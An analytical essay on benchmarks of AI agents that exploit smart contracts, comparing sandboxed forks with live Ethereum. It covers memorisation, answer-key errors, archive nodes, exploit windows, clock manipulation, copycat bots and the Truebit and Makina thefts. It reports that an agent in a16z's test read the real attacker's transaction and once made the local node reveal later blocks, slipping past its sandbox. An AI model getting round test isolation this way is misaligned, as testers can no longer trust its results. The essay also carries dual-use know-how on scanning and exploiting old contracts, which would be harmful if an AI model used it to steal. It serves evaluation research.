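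The explanation is plausible, but the dates don't support the comparison. Anthropic says Opus 4.7's training data runs to January 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* lists a cutoff of 1 December 2025 for GPT-5.5. Both models' training data could therefore include reports of most of the thefts that Huang and colleagues count as later than training. Also, if the 200 exploit cases have the same mix of dates as the full collection, only about 32 are from 2025 or later, so a six-point difference could easily be chance. The larger drop in detection is less likely to be chance, but it might only mean that recent thefts are harder to classify.

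The a16z crypto experiment suggests that remembering past exploits is of limited help in reproducing them. The thefts it tested came from DeFiHackLabs, so GPT-5.4 may have seen working reproductions of them in training, but whatever it remembered was rarely enough to rebuild an attack.

### Faults in the data and faults in the sandbox

Some of these problems, such as memorised answers and mistakes in the answer key, would disappear if testers ran different tasks in the same sandbox.

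OpenZeppelin looked for such mistakes in the part of EVMbench that models were least likely to have memorised, the audits from after August 2025. It found four flaws that the benchmark lists as valid and highly severe but that, in its judgement, nobody can exploit. All four are in contracts for Tempo, a blockchain designed for payments. One supposed flaw depends on a subtraction going below zero and wrapping round to a huge number. The contract uses a version of Solidity that stops the transaction when this happens. Another would let a trader cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract rejects orders without one. (The other two concern repeated withdrawals and signatures reused on a second chain.)

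OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest, since it sells audits and was preparing its own AI security tools, but anyone can check its arguments against the code. OpenAI does not say whether the three flaws it dropped were among these four.

Such errors distort the detection score more than the exploit score. In the detection test, an agent earns credit for repeating a false finding and loses it for correctly judging the code to be safe. An exploit has to move money, so an impossible task could only lower the exploit score. These errors therefore can't explain why EVMbench's 72% looks high.

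The four disputed flaws also show why fresh data is not always better. Most of EVMbench comes from open competitions, where many reviewers debated each finding. The Tempo tasks came from a separate auditing process, and Yukseloglu describes EVMbench's custom tasks as drawn from unreleased contracts. That made them hard to memorise, but probably also meant fewer people had checked them.

OpenAI itself warns that many widely used contracts receive far more scrutiny than competition code and may be harder to exploit. A contract that has held large sums for years has survived several audits, and thieves have had a strong incentive to break it the whole time. Benchmarks built on forks of past thefts have the same problem, because every contract in them has been robbed. A high score on them is evidence about weak contracts, so it would be a mistake to apply the same percentage to the whole $100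 billion.

The scores also don't account for false alarms, since neither EVMbench nor Peng and colleagues deduct points when an agent reports a flaw that doesn't exist. An auditor who receives 20 warnings, of which three are real, may lose more time than the agent saves. False alarms are less of a problem for a thief, who can test each warning on a private fork.

Other faults come from the sandbox itself and would remain with any set of tasks. They include an empty chain, a simplified stand-in for a real exchange, and agent access to future data. Only the effect of the last has been cleanly measured. Successes fell fivefold after a16z crypto hid future data from its agent. Even in the isolated version, the agent once got the local node to show it later blocks, and the testers had to close that route too.

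## Years of accumulated code, balances and records

Starting from an empty chain and using simplified stand-ins both leave out what a live chain has accumulated over the years. Ethereum has run since July 2015, so an agent working there today finds balances, settings and programs left by many users, some of whom are no longer active. This might make the agent's task harder because it has more to read. It might also make the task easier, since there are more assets the agent could steal.

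A chain's history has three parts. The first is the current state, such as the deposits in a lending contract or an odd setting somebody chose years ago. The second is the record of past transactions that produced this state. The third is old code, which keeps running as long as the chain does, even if its developers have disappeared.

Old code survives mainly because most contracts can't be changed. Huang and colleagues found that only 153 of the 541 thefts in CyberChainBench involved contracts designed to let someone replace the code. In the other 388, a developer who learned of the flaw could not have repaired it.

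Geth's *Archive mode*, part of the manual for a widely used program that runs Ethereum nodes, gives an inventory of the chain in June 2025. Each kind of sandbox keeps a different share of it:

| | Ethereum in June 2025 | Clean local chain | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | 301 million accounts and 1.3 billion stored values | Only what the testers set up | Everything, as of one block |
| Past transactions | 2.9 billion | None | Only by asking an outside source |
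| Code | 1.7 million programs | Only what the testers deploy | Everything, still running |

Geth stores identical code once, so it holds many more contracts than separate programs. The accounts, stored values and code take up only about 120 gigabytes. Past blocks and the results of their transactions take up over 900 gigabytes, and the information needed to look up past states takes up about another 840.

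### What an empty chain leaves out

The mock contracts that OpenAI sometimes uses in EVMbench do only what their developers thought of. For instance, some real tokens deduct a fee from every transfer, and contracts that don't account for the fee can record more money than they received. This kind of flaw would never show up with a mock token that always transfers the full amount. The testers know which flaw they want the agent to find, so they will have made sure the mock doesn't hide that one. But a mock probably contains little else, which makes the flaw easier to spot.

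An empty chain can also bring back flaws that have disappeared over time. Huang and colleagues' categories include "first-depositor inflation", where the first person to put money into a shared pool distorts the value of a share and gains at the expense of later depositors. This works only while the pool is empty or nearly empty. A pool with years of deposits is no longer vulnerable, but every pool on a clean chain starts empty unless the testers fill it. An agent that succeeded there would get credit for a theft that would fail on the established pool.

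Other flaws exist only in the chain's state. Xiao and colleagues attribute the WebKeyDAO theft, one of the two thefts that dominate their $4.6 million total, to misconfigured parameters. A tester who deployed the same code with sensible settings would have removed the flaw without noticing. A fork preserves the flaw because it copies the chain's state, including the bad settings.

The other large theft, FPC, depended on the other tokens and pools on the chain. Opus 4.5 took more than GPT-5 because it drained every exchange pool that traded the vulnerable token and went after other tokens with the same flaw. If the testers had deployed only one token and one pool, the two models might well have tied, so a test on an empty chain can miss differences in skill as well as money that could be stolen.

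### Archive nodes

A fork gets its state from a remote node, and most nodes don't keep old states. An ordinary full node keeps the states of roughly the last 128 blocks, according to *Ethereum Archive Node*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation. Those blocks cover about 26 minutes. The node can reconstruct an earlier state by re-executing old transactions, but this may take a lot of computation. An archive node keeps the state after every block, so it can supply an old state immediately. Benchmarks that fork the chain just before a past theft therefore depend on archive nodes.

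A Geth archive node in the older format needs more than 20 terabytes and can take months to build, while one in the newer format needs about 2 terabytes and two weeks. The newer format keeps one full state and, for each block, a list of the old values that the block replaced. Suppose an account had 5 ether after block 100 and its balance next changed in block 140. To find the balance at block 120, Geth uses an index of which blocks changed which accounts to locate the next change, then reads the old balance of 5 ether from the list for block 140.

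A research team could now store Ethereum's full history on one large disk. Huang and colleagues instead use Alchemy, a company that provides access to nodes. This is simpler for a benchmark that covers nine chains.

Archive nodes also provide old transactions, and an agent can request a trace, which shows every internal call and payment that a transaction made. Nethermind's *Archive nodes* explains that, to produce a trace, a node without a special index must first execute all the earlier transactions in the same block (Nethermind is another program for running Ethereum nodes).

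CyberChainBench has a tool for such traces but withholds it from the detection and exploit tasks, so agents can't use it to look up the theft they are supposed to reproduce. They also can't use it to study how ordinary customers used the contract before the theft, which any attacker on a live chain could do.

### Ethereum nodes are dropping old blocks

Until July 2025, every Ethereum node stored every block since 2015. That month, Garnett (2025) reported in *Partial history expiry announcement* that all the main node programs could now run without the blocks from before the Merge, Ethereum's switch from mining to validators in September 2022. Leaving out those blocks saves 300 to 500 gigabytes. In the example in Geth's *History Pruning*, deleting the contents of about two thirds of all blocks shrinks the database from 1.27 terabytes to 936 gigabytes.

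The deletion doesn't affect the current state. An account idle since 2015 still has its balance, and a contract from 2021 still runs. Geth also keeps the header of every block, a short summary that includes the previous block's fingerprint, so anyone who gets an old block from elsewhere can check that it is genuine.

More deletion is likely. EIP-4444, the plan behind the change, would let nodes discard anything older than 82,125 epochs (of 32 twelve-second slots each), or exactly 365 days, according to the site Ethereum Improvement Proposals. Since March 2026, Geth has also been able to delete blocks from before the Prague upgrade of May 2025, according to the release notes for Geth's *EMF Suppressor (v1.17.2)*. According to Nethermind's *History pruning*, a new Nethermind node skips the old contents by default on networks that support this, but deleting what a node already stores is optional.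 Reth, another node program, still keeps everything unless its operator chooses otherwise, according to Reth's *Pruning & Node Modes*.

Partial history expiry affects agent tests less than it might seem to, because a fork needs the state at its chosen block, and Nethermind has separate settings for storing past states and past blocks. Forks will keep working as long as somebody runs an archive node, but the transaction record becomes harder to get from an ordinary node. In its *Partial history expiry tweet thread*, the Ethereum Foundation told developers who need old blocks to start moving to outside providers. The sources Garnett lists for old blocks are institutions that host copies, files shared by torrent, and nodes that choose to keep everything.

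Missing records could also mislead an agent. If an agent asked for a contract's activity in 2021 and got an empty list, it might conclude that nobody had used the contract. Nethermind returns an error when the records are missing, so the agent knows to look elsewhere if the sandbox allows that.

### How past transactions help an attacker

The best evidence that the record has practical value comes from a conventional program, not an AI agent. In *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025) describe SKANF, a tool they built to search for flaws in contracts whose developers never published the source code. They tested it on trading bots, which are contracts that automated traders use to profit from the order of transactions in a block.

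SKANF relies on symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out which values lead to which parts of the code. A complicated contract has too many possible paths to explore them all. SKANF therefore starts from inputs already sent to the contract, which are known to pass its first checks and reach code that does something, and concentrates on variations of them.

The tool flagged 1,046 of 6,554 bots as vulnerable and produced working exploits for 394, with possible losses of $10.6 million. Yang and colleagues ran all the exploits on a disconnected copy of the chain. The tool also works without past transactions, though less efficiently, so an attacker doesn't need the record but can search faster with it.

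A language model could probably use the record in much the same way. Developers who publish no source code usually publish no list of functions either, but past calls show which functions people use and with what values. Nobody has tested how much this helps an agent. Researchers could do so by running the same agent on the same forks with and without access to earlier transactions, as long as it could not see the theft itself.

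### The Truebit theft

Truebit checks computations done outside Ethereum. One of its contracts, on Ethereum since 2021, sold and bought back the project's own token. On 8 January 2026 an attacker took 8,535 ether, worth about $26 million, from this contract, according to BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2026).

The flaw was an integer overflow: the token price calculation exceeded the maximum value and wrapped round to a very small number. Truebit's developers had used Solidity 0.6.10, which doesn't check for overflow by default, unlike versions 0.8 and later. DL News notes that people who write and audit new contracts now check carefully for such errors, so a contract written today would be much less likely to contain this one.

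The chain's old code, balances and records all mattered. The money was a reserve that the contract had accumulated, and the flaw came from programming habits common when it was written. Truebit never published the source code of the contract's working part, so BlockSec had to analyse decompiled bytecode. A record of earlier purchases and sales is a useful guide for that analysis, but the oldest part of the record is in blocks that nodes may now delete.

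Rekt's *Truebit* cites the security company PeckShield, which linked the attacker's wallet to a theft from another project, Sparkle, twelve days earlier. The article also quotes a researcher who observed that attackers were increasingly targeting old contracts.

The Truebit contract survived for almost five years with a well-known type of mistake in it, which weakens the argument that contracts that have held large sums for years must be hard to rob. Survival is good evidence of safety only if capable people have looked for flaws, and unpublished source code deters many of them.

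Only two of the models Cheng and colleagues tested could exploit Truebit. SCONE-bench's harness had no Truebit source code to give the models, so they presumably worked from bytecode, as the thief did. That may be why the others failed to exploit such a familiar flaw, although the test can't separate the effect of missing source code from other difficulties. A clean-chain benchmark made from published audits would not have included Truebit.

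### Contracts without published source code

Truebit is one of several unverified contracts that thieves have stolen from. A contract is unverified if no block explorer has matched source code to its bytecode. In June 2026 the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted thefts from such contracts. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* lists three besides Truebit: Trusted Volumes lost $5.9 million, Aperture Finance $3.2 million and Ekubo $1.4 million. The four losses total about $37 million, over 70% of it from Truebit. They show that unverified contracts can hold a lot of money, but are weak evidence of how much a typical one holds.

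Unverified contracts are also common. Yang and colleagues found no published source code for about 15% of the 50,000 most active contracts on Ethereum. In CyberChainBench, only bytecode is available for 116 of the 541 robbed contracts (21%). The higher share in CyberChainBench doesn't show that thieves prefer unverified contracts, because the benchmark covers nine chains and many of its targets were never among the most active.

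Huang and colleagues include the 116 contracts in the detection and exploit tasks but not in the repair task. They break down scores by difficulty and date, but not by whether source code was available. Comparing scores with and without source code would help show how much worse a model performs when it has to read bytecode, although the two groups of contracts may differ in other ways.

Xiao and colleagues' search for unknown flaws excluded unverified contracts, which removed 40% of the tokens that had met the earlier requirements. The search would have missed Truebit, whose contract was unverified, older than the six-month limit and on a different chain.

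Thieves have since taken far more from older contracts on the chain the agents searched. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* counts 33 thefts from outdated tokens and old contracts on BNB Chain (the current name of Binance Smart Chain) in the first half of 2026, each worth between $10,000 and several hundred thousand dollars. Together they come to at least $330,000, about ninety times the $3,694 that the agents found. The comparison is loose, because Beosin counted successes by any number of attackers over six months, whereas each agent examined each contract once. Still, it suggests that the agents searched a part of the chain with relatively little to steal.

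Beosin says attackers use AI tools to scan old contracts in bulk, and some developers told DL News the same. This is plausible, but Beosin sells security services, and a theft on the chain doesn't show what software the thief used to find the flaw.

### Does a long history help or hinder an agent?

Benchmarks spare an agent the difficulty of finding its own target on a large live chain. A fork may contain 1.7 million programs, but the harness specifies which one to attack, so the agent can ignore nearly all the rest. SCONE-bench also supplies source code and balances, but these help the agent far less than being told which contract to attack, since anyone who knows the contract can look them up in minutes.

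The number of programs on Ethereum is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Examining each one once would cost about $2.1 million at the $1.22 per contract that GPT-5 cost in Xiao and colleagues' search, which is less than a tenth of what the thief took from Truebit. The real cost could be several times higher, because bytecode takes longer to read and the models able to exploit Truebit may cost more to run. But an attacker wouldn't need to examine every program, because balances are public and a simple script can discard every contract that holds nothing.

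However, a live chain contains forgotten money, outdated code, bad settings and years of examples, and an agent can choose among them. A benchmark that leaves these out will understate how much an agent could find to steal. I think this understatement is the larger error for the search through 2,849 contracts, given what others took from old and unverified contracts soon afterwards.

A test on one named contract more likely errs in the opposite direction, because the agent doesn't have to search for its target and, on a clean chain, doesn't face most of the unrelated code. A fork restores that code but may not make the task much harder, since an agent that knows its target needs to read only the contracts connected to it. Those connections can still be hard to work out, and they contributed to the 110 failed attempts on recent thefts.

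### Clues from after the chosen block

A sandbox can also contain too much history. In a16z crypto's experiment, the agent looked up the real attacker's transaction on a block explorer, which includes records from after the block where the chain was forked.

CyberChainBench may have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues describe its network filter as a list of permitted services, including block explorers and archive nodes. Such a list would not by itself distinguish a request about the chosen block from one about the following day. The agents' instructions also forbid some actions, and the exploit task omits the transaction-tracing tool. Huang and colleagues report no leak and say the isolation protects the answers, so the weakness is unconfirmed.

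An archive node's settings can't hide recent blocks from an agent. Nethermind offers four kinds of setting, and an operator can limit how far back each one goes, but none has an upper limit. Testers have to put their own filter between the agent and the node to check the block number in every request.

Even an innocent request for source code can give an agent information that the thief didn't have. A block explorer shows the code that is public now, which a developer may have published only after the theft to help investigators. The agent would then read source code when the thief had only bytecode. If the contract was upgradeable, the explorer may also show the repaired version, and the agent could compare it with the old one to see exactly what the developers changed.

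## Time that passes while an agent works

Even when testers hide everything that happened after the chosen block, a fork differs from a live chain because it doesn't change on its own. Anvil normally makes a new block only when a transaction arrives, and usually only the agent sends transactions. The agent can read code for half an hour and then find every price and balance unchanged.

### Blocks that a sandbox skips

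A new Ethereum slot starts every twelve seconds, regardless of what else is happening on the network, according to *Part 2* of eth2book.info, an online book about Ethereum's design. EthLabs, a research group, proposed shortening slots to ten seconds but has shelved the idea, according to CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date*.

Ethereum has a slot for a new block every twelve seconds, so the 30 minutes that CyberChainBench allows for a task cover 150 slots. SCONE-bench's 60 minutes cover 300, and the six hours in Peng and colleagues' test cover 1,800. The live network adds slightly fewer blocks than that, since a slot stays empty if its validator is offline. BNB Chain, where nearly half of CyberChainBench's thefts took place, adds more because its blocks come faster.

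Each fork in the six-hour test starts one block before the real theft. An agent that started work on the live chain at that moment would have had only seconds, so all 110 attempts would have come too late. A real attacker could have started days earlier, when the flaw was probably already there. The test is therefore a reasonable way to measure whether an agent can write the exploit, but not whether it would have finished before the thief.

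### How long opportunities last

An opportunity closes when someone else takes the money, the owners fix or pause the contract, or the depositors leave. In the simplest model, opportunities close at a constant rate r, and the chance that one is still open after time T is

e^(−rT)

Suppose half of all opportunities close within a day. Then r is ln 2 / 24, or about 0.029 per hour. An opportunity has a 98.6% chance of surviving a 30-minute run and an 84% chance of surviving a six-hour run. After a week, less than 1% of opportunities would be left.

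Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, used real thefts to estimate the effect of delay. Their system, A1, gives a language model six tools for studying a contract and lets it test up to five versions of an exploit on a fork. They ran six models twice on each of 36 past thefts, and at least one run succeeded for 26 of the thefts. OpenAI's o3-pro did best, succeeding in 54.2% of its runs.

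For 19 of the thefts, they could also measure the attack window, which they define as the time between discovery and exploitation. For each model and each delay, they then drew 100,000 random pairs of one of the model's run times and one of the windows. A run was in time if the delay plus the run time was shorter than the window. The final estimate also includes the chance that the model writes a working exploit.

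Dividing the estimates by each model's success rate gives the share of windows that were still open. The results match whole numbers out of 18, not 19:

| Delay before the agent starts | Constant rate, half closed after a day (illustration) | Past windows still open when a typical run ends | o3-pro's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16 of 18 | 46.5% |
| 1 hour | 97% | 15 of 18 | 45.3% |
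| 6 hours | 84% | 13 of 18 | 38.1% |
| 12 hours | 71% | 10 of 18 | 30.0% |
| 1 day | 50% | 9 of 18 | 27.0% |
| 3 days | 13% | 8 of 18 | 24.0% |
| 7 days | 1% | 7 of 18 | 21.0% |

A week's delay eliminates a little over half of the successes. The success probability falls from 46.5% to 21.0% for o3-pro, and from 13.6% to 5.9% for the weakest model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's abstract makes delay look worse, giving a success probability of 86–89% for immediate detection and 6–21% after a week. The first range is only the chance that a run finishes in time, while the second, like the figures above, also counts the model's failures to write an exploit.

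The constant-rate model fits these data badly, because windows closed at a rate of about 0.58 per day on the first day and 0.04 per day over the next six. The likely reason is that thieves found some flaws within hours, while the flaws that survived the first day were mostly ones people had overlooked. This also helps explain why Gervais and Zhou calculate that scanning with o3-pro would stay profitable even with a 30-day delay, if one contract in 1,000 had such a flaw.

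The agent's speed hardly mattered. An average run took 34 minutes with o3-pro and 5.9 minutes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet o3-pro finished in time in 85.9% of the random pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 88.8%. Starting late causes a far greater loss, which benchmarks don't measure because the harness gives the agent its target.

These results rest on very few thefts. The published error margins are only a few tenths of a percentage point, but they reflect the number of random draws, not the number of windows. The finding that 39% of windows were still open after a week comes from only 18 windows, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 61%.

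The sample also contains only flaws that somebody eventually used to steal. It excludes unused flaws, which have no closing date, and flaws that the developers quietly fixed. A flaw can stay open for almost five years, as Truebit's did, or for about two and a half hours from deployment, as Resupply's did.

Exploit windows may be shorter now. Gervais and Zhou warn that past data would no longer apply if attackers also had A1, and Xiao and colleagues expect the time between a contract's deployment and its exploitation to keep shrinking as agents get cheaper and better. As models get better at writing exploits, closed windows also account for a larger share of the remaining failures. With no delay, o3-pro lost about 46 percentage points because it couldn't write the exploit and about 8 because the window had closed.

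### Moving the clock

To simulate the passage of time in Anvil, a tester has to advance both the clock and the block number, because some contracts read block timestamps and others count blocks. If the tester sets the clock a week ahead and makes only one new block, a contract that reads timestamps will behave as though a week has passed, but one that counts blocks will have advanced by one block instead of the 50,400 that Ethereum produces in a week.

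Other people's actions are harder to supply, and how much they matter depends on what the agent is waiting for.

Interest is the easiest case. A loan of 1,000 tokens at a fixed 6% a year accrues about 30 tokens in interest after six months, regardless of what other customers do. Many lending contracts adjust their rates to demand, so other customers' activity changes the exact figure, but usually not by enough to determine whether an exploit works.

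Moving the clock forward also works well for expiry dates, unless the contract needs a current price. The outside services that supply prices don't update on a fork, so after a one-day jump the latest price is a day old. A contract that rejects old prices will then revert the transaction. The clock change itself causes this pessimistic error, and the agent may wrongly conclude that the contract has no flaw.

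Price averages cause the opposite error. Some contracts use an average over many blocks, so that nobody can distort the price within one transaction. If someone holds a price at k times its normal level for m of the n blocks in the average, the average rises to

1 + (k − 1) × m / n

times normal. Over 30 minutes, or 150 blocks, doubling the price for one block raises the average by only 0.7%. Raising it by 10% takes 15 blocks, or three minutes. On a fork, the agent can push the price up and set the clock three minutes ahead, and the price will still be there. On Ethereum, other traders would have had 15 blocks in which to sell at the inflated price and bring it down again. Holding the price is the expensive part on a live chain, and in the sandbox it costs nothing.

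A sandbox can overstate or understate an agent's ability to win a governance vote. Some projects let the holders of a token vote on changes to their contracts. A proposal stays open for a set time, often several days, and a time lock may then delay the change so that users can object or withdraw their money. An agent with the clock commands can skip both delays, and it might win a vote that it would have lost on the real network, because nobody else votes in the sandbox. Without the commands, the agent runs out of time and scores zero, even if its plan would have worked.

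Whether a clock jump can simulate a delayed withdrawal depends on what imposes the delay. If a contract makes depositors wait seven days, a clock jump is enough, although on a live chain other people might have emptied the contract by then. But Ethereum itself makes validators wait at least 256 epochs, about 27 hours, before they can withdraw their deposits, according to eth2book.info's *Part 3*. Anvil doesn't simulate the validator network that handles those withdrawals, so the money wouldn't arrive even if the tester moved the clock forward by a month. The tester would have to add it by hand.

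A clock change can't produce a chain reorganisation either. Validators occasionally receive two conflicting blocks for the same slot. They keep the one supported by the most staked ether, as *Blocks* explains, and drop the other. A transaction that was only in the dropped block has to wait for a later block, where it may run after different transactions or fail. An agent on a live chain could see a payment succeed and then disappear. Testers can imitate this by returning Anvil to an earlier snapshot and replaying the transactions in a new order, but they have to decide which transactions to drop.

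Ethereum's rules can change during a long wait. CryptoPotato reports that the next upgrade, which raises the storage gas cost of creating a contract from 32,000 to 183,600 units, should reach the live network in late January or early February 2027. An Ethereum Foundation developer estimates that it could affect around 15,000 contracts. An agent that set a fork's clock three months ahead would still be under the old rules unless the testers changed those too.

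### Attacks that need several transactions

Few of these problems affect current scores. Nearly all of Huang and colleagues' cases fit into one transaction. OpenAI treats precise timing as out of scope because its grading preserves the order of an agent's transactions but not the intervals between them.

A single transaction also protects the attacker, because nobody can act between its steps and a failed step costs only the gas fee. If the chain has changed since the agent last looked, the attacker usually steals nothing and pays a small fee.

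In an attack spread over days, someone who buys a large stake to win a vote may lose the vote and be left with tokens that have fallen in price. A flash loan can't fund the stake because it must be repaid too soon. A1's results would not reflect the expense of buying the stake, since A1 gives each exploit on Ethereum 100,000 ether and 10 million units each of two tokens pegged to the dollar.

A1 also shows how a harness can accidentally rule out such attacks. No model solved HPAY, a theft of about $31,000, in any of 12 runs. Gervais and Zhou note that the known reproduction of the theft advances the chain by some blocks, but A1 runs each exploit as a single call and forbids the test commands that move the clock. They count time and multi-transaction sequences among three recurring obstacles in the ten thefts that no model solved. We can learn little about the models from their failures on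 HPAY, because the harness gave them no way to let blocks pass, which any attacker on a live chain can do by waiting.

In RFB, another of the thefts, the contract generated random numbers from data about the current block. A1 recognised the flaw but had no tool to work out when to send the transaction, and only one run in 12 succeeded. On a live chain, these values change with each new block, so an attacker gets about 150 chances in half an hour on Ethereum and more on BNB Chain, where this theft happened. A fork that stays at one block gives the same values every time.

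In these cases, a benchmark misses something the agent can do, but leaving out long attacks can also hide an agent's weaknesses. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete ten steps in a row only about 60% of the time (again an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate for attacks like these). The agent also has to remember its plan, notice what has changed and decide whether to continue, and none of the three benchmarks tests this over days.

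CyberChainBench provides limited evidence that agents do worse when an attack needs a longer plan. Huang and colleagues label 11% of their cases as hard, mostly attacks that chain together several projects and would take a person more than two hours to write. GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% on medium exploit tasks and 33.2% on hard ones, while Opus 4.6 fell from 42.7% to 13.0%. There were probably only about 20 hard tasks. These mostly fit into one transaction, so an attack with days between its steps could be harder still.

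If longer attacks are harder, adding them to a benchmark would probably lower an agent's percentage score while raising the total amount it could steal. An agent's success rate on short attacks may not hold for long ones.

### Rehearsal on a private fork

Free retries greatly raise the scores. When o3-pro could test only one version of its exploit, it succeeded in 13.9% of runs, compared with 54.2% when it could test five. Retries are still realistic for attacks that fit into one transaction, because a real attacker can also rehearse on a private fork.

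In one of A1's runs, the first version of the exploit failed because the agent lacked permission for a step. The second got past that step, but the agent had no market for the tokens it had gained. The third redeemed the tokens through the project itself for 2.36 ether. An attacker would send only the third version to the live chain, so the two failures would cost no gas and reveal nothing to others.

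Ethereum adds 170 blocks to the live chain during an average o3-pro rehearsal. When the run ends, the attacker can make a new fork, rerun the finished script in a few seconds and adjust it if prices have changed. This handles small changes in the state, but it does not help if someone has already taken the money.

For single-transaction thefts, a stationary chain therefore overstates an agent's success mainly because the opportunity might have closed before the agent finished. Going by Gervais and Zhou's windows, an agent that started as a window opened would have missed roughly one in six opportunities if it worked for an hour, and more than a quarter if it worked for six. An extra hour makes almost no difference for flaws like Truebit's that have stayed open for years.

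Rehearsing an attack on a private fork is much less useful when the attack takes days. An attacker can move the fork's clock to the end of a vote and check that the remaining steps run, but the other token holders vote only on the live chain, so the rehearsal can't show how they will vote.

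## Rivals, defenders and markets that react

A private fork has no voters, thieves, traders or security staff. On a live chain, an agent with a working exploit still has to get its transaction into a block before a rival copies it or a defender steps in, and a trading agent has to deal with people who respond to its orders.

### How a transaction reaches a block

The validator chosen for a slot rarely assembles the block itself. Specialists called block builders assemble candidate blocks and bid for the slot, and the validator takes the highest bid (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026, *No Place to Hide*). By 2024, such builders produced over 90% of blocks (Shou, Ke and colleagues, 2024, *BACKRUNNER*).

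Builders get transactions from a public pool, which anyone can read, and from a private channel that carries transactions straight to them. Traders called searchers run bots that watch the public pool for profitable opportunities. When a bot finds one, it sends builders a payment and a bundle, which is a group of transactions to execute together in a fixed order. Builders earn more by accepting the higher-paying arrangement, so a copy of someone's transaction can run before the original if it comes with a larger payment.

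Anvil has no builders or searchers, so nobody else reads the agent's transaction first.

### The Makina theft

Makina is a service that manages deposits through smart contracts. On 20 January 2026, an exchange pool for its dollar token lost 1,299 ether, worth about $4.13 million, to theft, but the person who prepared the attack got none of it.

Rekt's *Makina*, which draws on the project's own incident update, reports that the attacker put an exploit contract on the chain in block 24,273,361. A searcher decompiled it, built another version and carried out the theft in the next block.

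Press accounts disagree about who ended up with the money, but CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis* shows that 1,023 ether went to one wallet and 276 to a validator. Rekt traces both sums through an address labelled as a block builder, so the builder's side kept 79%. The Block's *Makina Finance suffers $5 million stablecoin pool exploit* (2026) reported on the first morning that a builder had taken $4.14 million, while one passage in QuillAudits' *Makina’s $4M Hack* (2026) credits the bot with only 276 ether, which was the validator's share.

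The larger figures measure the pool's loss. Protos' *Gmak! Flash loan hack hits DeFi platform Makina for $5M* cites BlockSec's figure of 5.1 million USDC (a token pegged to the dollar). Some of the difference went to other traders, since Makina later recovered about 230,000 USDC from trades that followed the exploit.

The builder and the validator returned most of the money. The builder returned about 920 ether and kept 10% as a reward under Safe Harbor, SEAL's legal framework for people who rescue funds, according to AMBCrypto's *Makina recovers majority of funds from exploit* (2026). QuillAudits reports that the validator returned 157 ether.

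Mythos Preview was the only model Cheng and colleagues tested that could reproduce this theft. If the model took as much from Makina as the bot did, the theft accounted for about an eighth of its $35 million in simulated takings. The real attacker earned nothing, despite having an exploit good enough for someone else to copy, so the model's result is much better evidence of skill than of income.

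### Bots that copy exploits

*The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) had shown several years earlier that a program could do this kind of copying. Its tool, APE, copies a profitable transaction without working out why it is profitable. APE runs the pending transaction on a local copy of the chain, identifies which account gains, and tries to substitute its own. If a contract accepts calls only from its owner, APE generates a copy without that restriction and checks that the copy still makes a profit. This took 0.07 seconds on average, at a time when Ethereum produced a block about every 13 seconds.

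Over the year to July 2022, APE could have made $149 million on Ethereum and $43 million on Binance Smart Chain. About $74 million of that came from 35 known attacks. But these gains are also simulated, and Qin and colleagues assume that APE's operator can always get ahead of everyone else. If several people ran such a tool, they would bid against one another.

Shou and colleagues saw this happen in September 2023. They set up their own vulnerable contract on Binance Smart Chain with $3,000 in it, then sent a public transaction to take the money. At least six bots tried to take it first. They made 189 bids in under 600 milliseconds and drove the gas price from 10 to 60,000 gwei. The winner kept less than $500, and most of the rest went to validators.

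Copying can begin before the theft, as it did at Makina. In 50 of the 54 thefts that Shou and colleagues studied, the attacker's contract was on the chain at least a second before its first use. Copying can also continue after the theft. The first attack on a project called INS20 took $2,000, and later ones took more than $692,000. This matters for FPC, where Opus 4.5 drained many pools, because on a fork no one else drains the remaining pools first. On a live chain, the first withdrawal would show everyone else the method, so an agent that needed several transactions might not reach the last pool in time.

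### Private channels

An attacker can avoid being copied by submitting a transaction privately, because bots can't copy a transaction they can't see. Most trades on Ethereum are now submitted this way. Heimbach and colleagues put the public pool's share of exchange trades at under 20% in mid-2026, down from 60% three years earlier. *SoK* (2026), a survey of profits from transaction ordering, likewise quotes an estimate of 80% private use.

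Thieves have also moved to private transactions. *Demystifying Private Transactions and Their Impact in PoW and PoS Ethereum* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found them in 41% of attacks between September 2022 and the end of 2023, up from 11% in the previous fifteen months. Shou and colleagues found a higher rate in a sample of thefts of at least $100,000 each, some of them from a later period. In that sample, monitors saw only 17 of the 158 attack transactions before they reached a block. Bots intercepted 18, so at least one attack that the monitors missed was visible to someone else.

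Private channels can leak. Heimbach and colleagues looked for sandwich attacks, in which a bot trades just ahead of someone to move the price against them, then reverses the trade. In three years they found 30,607 on private Ethereum transactions, all by seven bots that apparently belong to one operator. Order-flow auctions show private transactions to searchers, who can bid to trade directly after them. Nearly two thirds of the victims' transactions appeared in records of these auctions, which a thief has no reason to use.

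Exposure through dropped blocks is harder to avoid, because everyone can read the private transactions inside them. Heimbach and colleagues counted 9,297 dropped blocks over two and a half years, or about one slot in 700. Of the 56,730 private trades those blocks exposed, bots later sandwiched 2,875, about 5%. Any single transaction is therefore very unlikely to be both exposed this way and sandwiched.

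The builder always sees the transaction, and *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* points out that it could replace a searcher's bundle with its own copy and keep the profit. Heimbach and colleagues found no builder with a suspicious share of the private sandwiches, which is mildly reassuring. But a sandwich on Ethereum earned about $20 before fees, and a builder might behave differently if it could take $4 million.

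Ignoring copyists causes a smaller error than Makina suggests if the thief submits transactions privately. But private submission doesn't protect the thief from someone who finds the same flaw independently and acts sooner.

### Monitoring, pauses and rescues

Hypernative, a monitoring service, alerted Makina's defenders one block before the theft, or about twelve seconds on Ethereum. Makina's security council paused the project's contracts only after the money was gone, though the pause may have protected the rest of the roughly $100 million in the project.

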